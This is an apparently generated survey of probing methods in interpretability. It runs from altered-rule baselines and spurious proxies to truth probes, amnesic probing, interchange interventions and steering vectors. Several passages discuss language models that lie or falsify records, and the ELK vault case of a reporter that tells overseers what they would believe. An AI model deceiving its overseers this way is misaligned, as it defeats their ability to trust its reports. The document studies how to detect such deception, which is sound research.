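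The mediated figures are also biased. After a single command, the true and altered rules give identical labels whenever that command handles a marker, which happens in about two cases in five. Those cases can't show a difference between the rules. After six or more commands, such complete agreement is rare. The figures of 7 and 15 points are good evidence that the raw ranking is misleading, but they don't show that the model represents the bound states twice as well.

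A positive mediated accuracy shows that training on text from the true rules made the robot's state easier for the probe to obtain, but it doesn't establish that the model computes that state. Suppose the model keeps only a list of commands, but stores "turn right" and "turn left" as opposite vectors because each undoes the other. This would help a probe work out the robot's direction under the true rules. It would help less under the rotation, where "turn right" and "move" undo each other. Swapping the two turns would make no difference, since they would still be opposites. Jin and Rinard found the same pattern across their three baselines.

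This explanation is less convincing for the linear probe. The effect of a move depends on which way the robot is facing, and a linear probe can't compute that effect from separately stored commands. Yet the linear probe's mediated accuracy was also positive, although it was the lowest of the three probes in every design.

### Why the probe's size doesn't carry the effect

Jin and Rinard think that altered rules make it unnecessary to insist on simple probes, and they explain why by distinguishing mediators from moderators. In the gas grill, the flame is a mediator because it carries the effect of the gas to the meat. The igniter is a moderator because it doesn't carry that effect, but the effect depends on someone pressing it.

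The number of layers in a probe, its training settings and the number of labelled examples are all moderators in this sense. The rules of the robot's world don't influence how many layers a researcher chooses, so none of their effect can pass through that choice, which can only make the measured effect larger or smaller. If any probe gives a positive result with a valid baseline, the effect exists.

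Larger probes often revealed more in the second experiment. The probe with two hidden layers had the highest raw accuracy in all four designs and the highest mediated accuracy in two of them. Jin and Rinard also repeated the measurements with the probe settings from their first experiment, which meant no dropout, larger batches, five times as many training steps and a fifth of the examples. All four mediated accuracies remained positive, but the two that used the same group of states for training and scoring fell slightly.

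However, a probe can be too powerful for this method. A probe that could execute the commands under any rules would score perfectly on both sets of labels, so the mediated accuracy would be zero even if the model tracked every move the robot made. The first experiment showed signs of this. Swapping the turns lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 points but the largest probe's by only 1.7. Altered rules therefore protect against false positives from complex probes, but not against false negatives.

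### Variables without an alternative world

The altered rules must also produce different text. If $M$ and $M'$ generate the same text, training a model on one is the same as training it on the other, so $\text{acc}(M', M) = \text{acc}(M, M)$ and the indirect effect is zero.

This excludes the rival explanations that make an outcome free. On the ring of four, for instance, suppose a probe is trained on the bound positions of a model that adds 1. It gets every free position right when scored against labels from that rule, and every one wrong when scored against labels from the rule that subtracts 1. The training text fits both rules equally well, so none of this 100-point difference is an effect of the text. The first condition fails here because a model trained on text from the subtracting rule would still add 1, so $\text{acc}(M', M')$ is 0%.

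Mediated accuracy on free states therefore compares the true rules with rules that the data already exclude. It can show that the training text influenced how the model represents those states, but it does not measure the model's inductive bias towards the true rules over other rules that fit the same text.

Part of speech poses a similar problem, because Jin and Rinard have no alternative world from which to take the altered labels. They conclude that any measurement is biased when a task has only one possible right answer. Swapping a hundred nouns with a hundred adverbs throughout the corpus might avoid this. The swap would change the text and is its own inverse, so the symmetry argument might apply if the words in each pair were about equally common. But this would test whether the model groups words by how they are used, which is a narrower question than whether it represents parts of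 speech.

Even where the rules are explicit, a suitable symmetry may not exist. A researcher could relabel Othello games with a different rule for flipping discs, but renaming the moves would not turn one game into the other, so the new rule might be harder for a probe to learn. The researcher would then have to train a second model to check whether the baseline was valid.

### Later studies

Altered rules do not seem to have become a standard control for probes. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) cites the grid-world finding as a reason to expect that models represent the programs they work on. The study applied linear probes to two language models acting as coding agents, which edit real software over dozens of steps. The probes predicted whether the current code would pass its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83, and predicted the outcomes of edits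 up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance.

As a control, Silva and colleagues trained the same probes on shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50. They take this to confirm that the signal is in the representation and isn't an artefact of the probe's capacity. But they scored the probes on new tasks, where no probe could predict shuffled labels, whatever its capacity. The control also doesn't rule out that the probe classifies the code using other information in the vectors, such as the output of tests the agent has just run.

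*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control on tasks with explicit rules, including bracket nesting and successive rearrangements of three objects. Its control probes learned from label sequences that belonged to other inputs. They scored no better than guessing from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%. As in the grid world, this rules out the possibility that the real probes were only guessing from position, but they could still be computing the state from a record of the input. In the rearrangement task, a researcher could test for that by changing which rearrangement each token stands for.

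The symmetry argument would fail for a pretrained language model even with a simple swap. Training on ordinary English and computer code has already given the model associations with "left" and "right", so renaming the commands no longer gives an equivalent experiment. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests how such associations affect a model's behaviour, without using a probe. Its benchmark leaves programs unchanged, gives the model altered rules for executing them and measures whether the model's reasoning follows those rules. The paper concludes that models rely on the meanings they have already learned, which suggests that a probe on a pretrained model could favour a command's usual meaning for reasons unrelated to the text under study.

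## When several variables fit the probe's labels

A probe's labelled examples can fit several variables, much as a model's training data can fit several explanations of a latent variable. If every positive review in a probing dataset is short and every negative one is long, a probe that detects length and a probe that detects sentiment make the same predictions. The probe's inductive bias then determines which variable it detects. Scoring the probe on held-out reviews from the same dataset doesn't show which one it is, because the positive reviews are short there too.

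### A proxy that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a target and a proxy each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and they agree in 95% of cases. A probe that reads only the proxy predicts the target with 95% accuracy on similar data, 50% on data where the two are independent, and 0% on data where they always differ.

In a training set of 1,000 such examples, only the 50 on which the variables disagree can train a probe to use the target rather than another variable. These may be enough if the target is clearly readable from the representation, since reading it removes the last 50 errors. But a probe can reach 95% accuracy by reading another variable, even if the representation doesn't contain the target at all.

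A probe can also learn the proxy when the network does represent the target. Suppose a linear probe could recover the target from the representation with 90% accuracy, its errors are unrelated to the proxy's, and the proxy is right more often. A probe that combines the two signals then does best by following the proxy whenever they conflict. Its predictions match the proxy in every case, so its accuracy falls to 50% on data where the proxy is uninformative.

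Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, measured this effect for a concept that the network did not need for its task. They trained the network to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never". They then probed it for negation on datasets with different correlations between negation and contradiction. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the two were uncorrelated and rose with the correlation, although the network being probed did not change. An experiment on artificial sentences showed the same pattern.

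They also proved that a probe can use a proxy even when the target alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. For example, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the representation be two numbers, $u$ for the target and $v$ for the proxy. The hard training examples have $u = y$ and $v = y$. The easy ones have $u = 3y$ and $v = -y$.

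A probe that reads only $u$ classifies everything correctly, and its boundary lies at distance 1 from the hard examples. A probe that reads $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ also classifies everything correctly, but its nearest examples are further away:

$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{3-1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41$$

Max-margin training therefore gives the proxy as much weight as the target. If a new hard example has $v = -y$, the two contributions cancel and the probe can't classify it.

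To detect this, Kumar and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy on the minority of examples where target and proxy disagree, $\text{Acc}_{\min}$, with that of a clean probe, $\text{Acc}^*_{\min}$, trained on data where the proxy never varies:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\min}}{\text{Acc}^*_{\min}} \right|$$

In the 95% example, the probe that reads the proxy gets every minority case wrong, so its spuriousness is 1. A researcher can calculate spuriousness only for a proxy that someone has thought of and labelled.

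### Separating concepts that occur together

If two balanced binary variables agree in 95% of cases, their correlation is 0.9. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes and other methods separate concepts at different levels of correlation. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They made chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the training data. They scored each method by the correlation between its output and the true labels on 1,007 test sentences, averaged over the concepts.

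On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes' scores stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Up to a correlation of 0.9, the probes still did better than sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the right method, correlation between concepts may not be a great concern unless it is nearly complete. Kumar and colleagues' results are less reassuring, but they tested a different situation. A linear probe could read all four of Mueller and colleagues' concepts accurately, whereas negation was missing from the classifier that Kumar and colleagues probed.

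When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a limit on testing, since we can't check whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless we observe one changing without the other. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, a couple of examples in which one concept occurs without the other can be enough to separate them.

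Changing one concept can also affect others, even when a probe can read each separately. Most of the autoencoders' features responded to a single concept, but altering the best feature for one concept often shifted others. With a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M, at a training correlation of only 0.1, the effect on the intended concept averaged 0.29 times the combined effect on unrelated ones. The best autoencoder design raised this ratio to 0.84. Mueller and colleagues measured these effects with probes on the last layer, so some of the apparent change in other concepts could come from those probes reading more than one concept.

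### Two readers of the same labels

Truth is hard to probe for because many other variables correlate with it. A true statement is usually also one that people believe, that a model assigns high probability, and that an honest assistant would make.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the labels can't separate the candidate variables at all. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera kept showing it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such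 as whether the diamond is still there. A reporter does the same job as a probe but could be much larger.

People can label only the situations they understand, and two different reporters fit those labels. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from seeing the planned actions and the predicted footage. Both answer correctly whenever a person could tell what had happened, so they have the same training loss. If the plan is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

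Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case. Training on easy questions doesn't meet that standard because it could produce the human simulator, though they don't claim that it usually would. A linear probe could hardly simulate human reasoning by itself, so it could act as a human simulator only if the network already represented what people would conclude. This is plausible for a language model, since some record of what people believe makes it easier to predict the text they write.

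### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe $p$ then assigns each text a probability of being true. Training minimises the average of

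$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second term is zero when one of the probabilities is zero, so it prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after adjusting for their preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. With the same misleading examples, CCS scored 83.8% on UnifiedQA, slightly more than without them. This is some evidence that CCS found something other than the answer the model would output.

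However, a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that it can do so using any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If a probe outputs $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, the two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero. The loss is therefore zero for every question, although the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters. They also proved that one can alter any probe to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss, if the loss treats "Yes" and "No" symmetrically.

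The theorems don't show that a linear probe could express such a property or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each film review and used CCS to look for the review's sentiment. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the text instead included a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

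In a subtler version, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer for new texts about companies, and the others predicted the right one. These probes differed only in their random starting weights, so the data and the loss did not determine which answer a probe learned to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their result with Alice's stated opinions is ambiguous. The two texts for each review end with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". A probe could reproduce Alice's opinion by detecting whether the last word matches the one she used, without representing anyone's opinion.

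Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, as we should expect when the distracting variable is assigned at random and the labels contradict it half the time. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already found in tests that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency can't guarantee a probe has found truth. The beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be just as consistent as the model's own.

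### Lie detectors with the cues removed

Labelled training data can be ambiguous in the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested published linear probes for truth, lies and deception on models playing characters who deny established facts. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The test set has 8,916 responses from three models. Each question has a true answer, which the model gave as an ordinary assistant, and a false one, which it gave in character.

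In this form, the instructions at the start of the conversation reveal which answers are false. To remove that cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same instructions to play the character. They also built three sets of questions in which true answers lack something that usually accompanies truth:

- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the text reward false answers, so the model considers a false answer more probable.
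- *Character's belief.* The character privately believes the false answer, but the instructions don't require the character to express it.
- *Compliance.* The false answer follows an instruction and the true one doesn't. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "[11]" or "(13)".

The table shows AUCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

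| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?", after similar instructions | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
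| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four probes perform about equally well until the cue is removed. The probe in the first row was trained on a set with no false statements, where instructions alone determined the labels, and it did worse than guessing once the instructions were the same. The probe in the second row, also trained with instructions to be honest or deceptive, did worse than guessing too. The probes in the third and fourth rows, whose training labels didn't depend on such instructions, barely changed. Training with opposing instructions can't fully explain the drops, because another probe trained that way fell only from 0.92 to 0.82.

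All four did very badly on the compliance test, ranking obedient false answers above disobedient true ones. In their training data, false answers were apparently also disobedient, perhaps because developers train assistants to be honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves. They started with true and false statements and added questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, labelling each answer by whether it was factually correct. In the added examples, the false answer follows the instructions, and the model assigns it a probability above 99%. As they acknowledge, the probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because its training data separated those variables from truth. The probe's score of 0.98 with characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters.

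Other evaluations also show deception probes responding to things that accompany deception. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built test sets of honest texts, including sarcasm, role-play, recitation and translation, that share surface features with deceptive ones. Two published deception probes wrongly flagged texts in these sets as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such probes may react to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters or negative sentiment.

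*AgentDecept* (2026) used linear probes to detect falsification in records of AI agents at work. The probes reached an AUC of 0.979, but detected only 56.8% of the falsified records at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the records afterwards. The probes therefore can't have detected anything that was present only in Gemini's activations. They may still be useful for auditing, but their AUC shows how much of the evidence for falsification was available from the record alone.

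### When a truth probe scores below chance

Ambiguous labels can make a truth probe rank a deceptive model's answers backwards, which might suggest that the model has learned to hide the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this using a simple game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a probe for the secret bit on conversations with the ally.

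The true bit always matches the answer that the game requires in conversations with an ally, and is always its opposite in conversations with a rival. A probe with an AUC of $a$ for the true bit on rival conversations must therefore have an AUC of $1 - a$ for the required answer. Jayabahu's probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's score was no evidence that the model had discarded the bit.

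The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two variables may not account for all of the improvement. The bit is the exclusive-or of the required answer and the speaker's role, so a linear probe can't have computed it from them, at least if the model stored them separately. But the prompt gives the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the input.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows how much a probe's inductive bias can matter. A Llama model that had not been trained to deceive was instructed to lie to rivals, with the instruction worded in several ways. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that wording with a probe trained on another. Both were 100% accurate in held-out conversations with allies, so their accuracy there did not reveal how differently they would perform with rivals. On the same conversations with rivals, the first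 probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

### What transfer to new data can and can't establish

If a probe stays accurate on data where the target and a proxy often differ, it isn't relying on that proxy alone. In the 95% example, if the two variables were made independent, a probe that used only the proxy would get about 50 out of 100 cases right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 90 would rule out that explanation. Marks and Tegmark's truth probe passed a test of this kind when it transferred from number comparisons to translations, where wording cues from the comparisons were useless.

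Separating the variables in the training data can be even better, because a probe that reads the proxy will then get some of the training labels wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them using instructions to answer wrongly, and Jayabahu did so by including rivals. Each new kind of example rules out some of the variables that previously fit the labels.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, between two conversations in which a model was asked the same question and given a hint. The correct answer was C, and the hint pointed to C in the first conversation and to D in the second. Both times, the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning, gave the answer it suggested and left the hint out of its visible reply. It then answered "Yes" to a follow-up question, which was true in the first conversation and a lie in the second. One probe scored the lie above all 197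 honest cases for that model, and the honest reply below all 197 deceptive ones. The presence of a hint can't explain this, since both conversations had one. But the model's original answer was right in the first conversation and wrong in the second, so a probe that detected wrong answers could also have separated this pair.

A transfer test therefore rules out only the variables it separates from the target. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads answers to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the tests for likelihood, the character's belief and compliance. When true and false answers followed the same instructions to play a character, its AUC was 0.171. Another variable must have caused this failure, but von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified it. A probe can also combine several proxies, each of which works on a different test.

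Failure to transfer is ambiguous too, because the probe may have read a proxy, or it may have read the target in a form that the model doesn't use in the new setting. In the second case, a probe trained on both settings might find a direction that works in each, or it might learn two separate rules.

Every such test also needs correct labels for the new cases. Researchers can distinguish truth from popular belief by asking about common misconceptions, because they know the right answers. They can't use this method to distinguish truth from their own beliefs. In the vault example, they could stage a theft and tamper with the camera without telling the people who label the footage. A reporter that still detected the theft would not be simulating those people. It might be simulating someone who knew what the researchers knew, in which case it could still miss a form of tampering that no researcher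 had thought of.

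## Whether the model uses the decoded variable

Even if a probe reads exactly the intended variable on every dataset tested, that variable may be left over from earlier processing, like the robot's direction after the last action of a program. To test whether the model uses the variable, researchers have to change its representation and see what happens to the output.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

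Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection. They repeated the procedure with singular subjects and with singular objects.

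The table gives probe accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, for one of the recurrent networks. Some networks started with word embeddings trained on other text, and others with random ones.

| Property | Trained embeddings, property varies | Trained embeddings, property fixed | Random embeddings, property varies | Random embeddings, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
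| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the trained embeddings, so a probe on such a network partly measures what was learned in an earlier training task.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, an automatic parser sorted the sentences, and its labels matched the probing benchmark's only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. Second, the results show only that the task didn't require tense. A network trained on past-tense pairs might still answer differently when the tense changes, and the researchers didn't test this.

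In a cleaner version, Ravichander and colleagues used pairs of strings made of a's and b's, and the answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" far better than chance, though less well in smaller networks. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps information that the task doesn't require.

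### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting a property from the representation. They proceed in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every vector. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with $h - (w^\top h)\,w$, which has no component along $w$.
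3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too, until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the resulting vectors to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

Deleting anything from a representation may harm the output, so researchers who delete the directions that encode a property also test deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does as much damage, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the property.

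They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT reproduced a word 94% of the time when that word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
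| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting part of speech hurt it far more than deleting random directions. Deleting grammatical relations removed so much of the vector that deleting as many random directions was almost as harmful, so the large drop in performance is little evidence of whether the model uses them.

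Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance to the model, and report a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because with six properties a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They also ranked the properties by word accuracy after deletion, without subtracting the damage from random deletion. Ranking them by the gap between the last two columns gives a correlation with probe accuracy of about 0.58, which isn't significant either. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable variable can be unimportant to later computation.

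That conclusion holds only for the layer tested. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers lowered its accuracy somewhat, so BERT may use them there but no longer use them by the last layer. Probes also don't reliably identify the important layers. When the word was visible, probes could read its part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but deleting part of speech did by far the most damage in layer 11 of 12.

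A deletion can also remove too little, because the method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may rebuild a property from what remains. After a deletion from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered part of speech with a loss of only 6 to 13 points.

Erasure can remove too much if the property correlates with others. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Suppose one direction in the representation encodes the verb's number and another encodes which verb it is. Erasing the number direction is the right intervention, but a probe can still predict the number from the verb's identity. A procedure that continues until every probe fails would erase the verb's identity too.

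To avoid this, they combine the number component of one vector with the remaining components of another, chosen independently. This breaks the correlation and lets them measure how much each part affects the model's choice between singular and plural. By this measure, a single direction contained a large share of the information about verb number in English. In two language models, changing the value along that direction also controlled whether the generated verbs were singular or plural. The same approach didn't control grammatical gender in French.

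### Swapping a variable between two runs

A deletion shows that something in the removed directions matters, but an interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. Suppose a model of the ring of four adds 1 at each step. The counter starts at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and both runs take two steps. After the first step, a researcher copies the part of the second run's representation that she believes holds the position into the first run. If the model uses that part, the first run continues from 2 and ends at 3. Otherwise, it still ends at 2. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

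A model that subtracts 1 would also end at 3, because the copied position would be 0 and the remaining step would lead from there to 3. This swap therefore shows that the model uses a position but not which rule it follows. Copying the second run's starting position, 1, into the first run after one step would distinguish the rules, provided the model uses the same code for a position throughout. With one step left, a model that adds would end at 2, and one that subtracts would end at 0.

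Researchers seldom know in advance which part of a vector holds a variable. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find it. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the search learns an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites each vector $h$ in new coordinates, with the first $k$ reserved for the variable. A swap then produces

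$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_{1 \ldots k},\; \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{k+1 \ldots d}\big)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match those of a proposed algorithm. In the original method, $\phi$ can only rotate or reflect the space. The map learns from labelled examples, as a probe does, so the same question arises of how much it contributes itself.

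### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, almost any network can be perfectly aligned with almost any algorithm for the task the network performs. The main conditions are that the network already solves the task, that every layer gives each input a different vector, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

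If every input has its own vector, a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can identify which two runs went into a mixture and turn the mixture into a vector that produces the output the algorithm calls for. Pimentel and colleagues relied on the same condition in their argument about perfect probes. An unrestricted alignment can carry out the algorithm's remaining steps itself, just as an unrestricted probe can compute the variable itself.

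The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They used a small network that takes two pairs of items and determines whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the proposed algorithm fitted the first layers better than the third, which suggested that the network computed the two comparisons early. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it even fitted a network with random weights more than 80% of the time.

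The same thing happened with the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task.

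Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps removes the guarantee of success. On the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may perform part of the computation. The nonlinear alignment failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. An interchange result therefore needs much the same controls as a probe score: a random network, a limit on the map's complexity and a test on cases unlike those used to fit the map.

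### Many steering vectors with similar effects

A simpler intervention is to add a vector to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. This steering vector is typically the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, but it can also be the direction that a linear probe reads. Even if adding the vector makes the text more polite, the model may not represent politeness along that direction.

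But many other vectors would have the same effect. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activations changes the average politeness of the output by approximately $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the politeness score with respect to the activations, averaged over the prompts. Adding any vector perpendicular to $g$ to $v$ doesn't change $g^\top v$. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, these perpendicular vectors form a 4,095-dimensional subspace.

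Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the entire output. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the score of every token. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect:

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a suitable $v_0$ exists. $J$ has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so zero may be the only vector it maps to zero. $J$ also varies by prompt, and $v_0$ would have to work for every prompt. The paper's evidence is that the activations from 200 prompts occupy few dimensions. If each prompt supplied one vector, the activations couldn't occupy more than 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of how the model uses the rest.

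The experiments support the weaker claim better. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and then added random perpendicular vectors of length 1. The trait scores changed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and researchers conventionally regard changes below 0.2 as negligible. In a test with different prompts, however, the change for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to classifier noise.

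A perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so such vectors clearly affect the output. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the scores even more. The paper treats this as reassuring, but it would happen even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as either is long, so the perpendicular vector would have about 0.71 times the effect of the replacement. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

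Whether a steering vector is unique therefore depends on what the researcher measures. An average trait score determines almost nothing about the vector beyond its effect on that score, though measuring every token's probability on every prompt may determine much more. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the work, lists assumptions that could make the vector unique, such as statistical independence and sparsity, but the experiments on Llama and Qwen don't test whether they would.

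### Too many explanations and too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why evidence about a network may not single out one explanation. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. For example, a probe meant to detect sentiment might actually detect the length of a review. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

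For example, suppose a network stores a yes-or-no variable twice, as $u$ and $v$, and outputs $\max(u, v)$. When both are 1, deleting $u$ changes nothing because $v$ still gives an output of 1. A researcher who deleted only $u$, or only $v$, would conclude that the network doesn't use the deleted copy. Yet when both are 0, copying a 1 into $u$ changes the output to 1. The results are consistent because deletion tests whether $u$ is necessary for the output, while copying tests whether $u$ is sufficient to change it. Joshi and colleagues make this distinction and recommend testing for both necessity and sufficiency.

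Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity or preferring the simplest account that fits. That would not help with the two copies, because the model contains both. Finding them takes more varied interventions, such as deleting $u$ and $v$ separately and then together.

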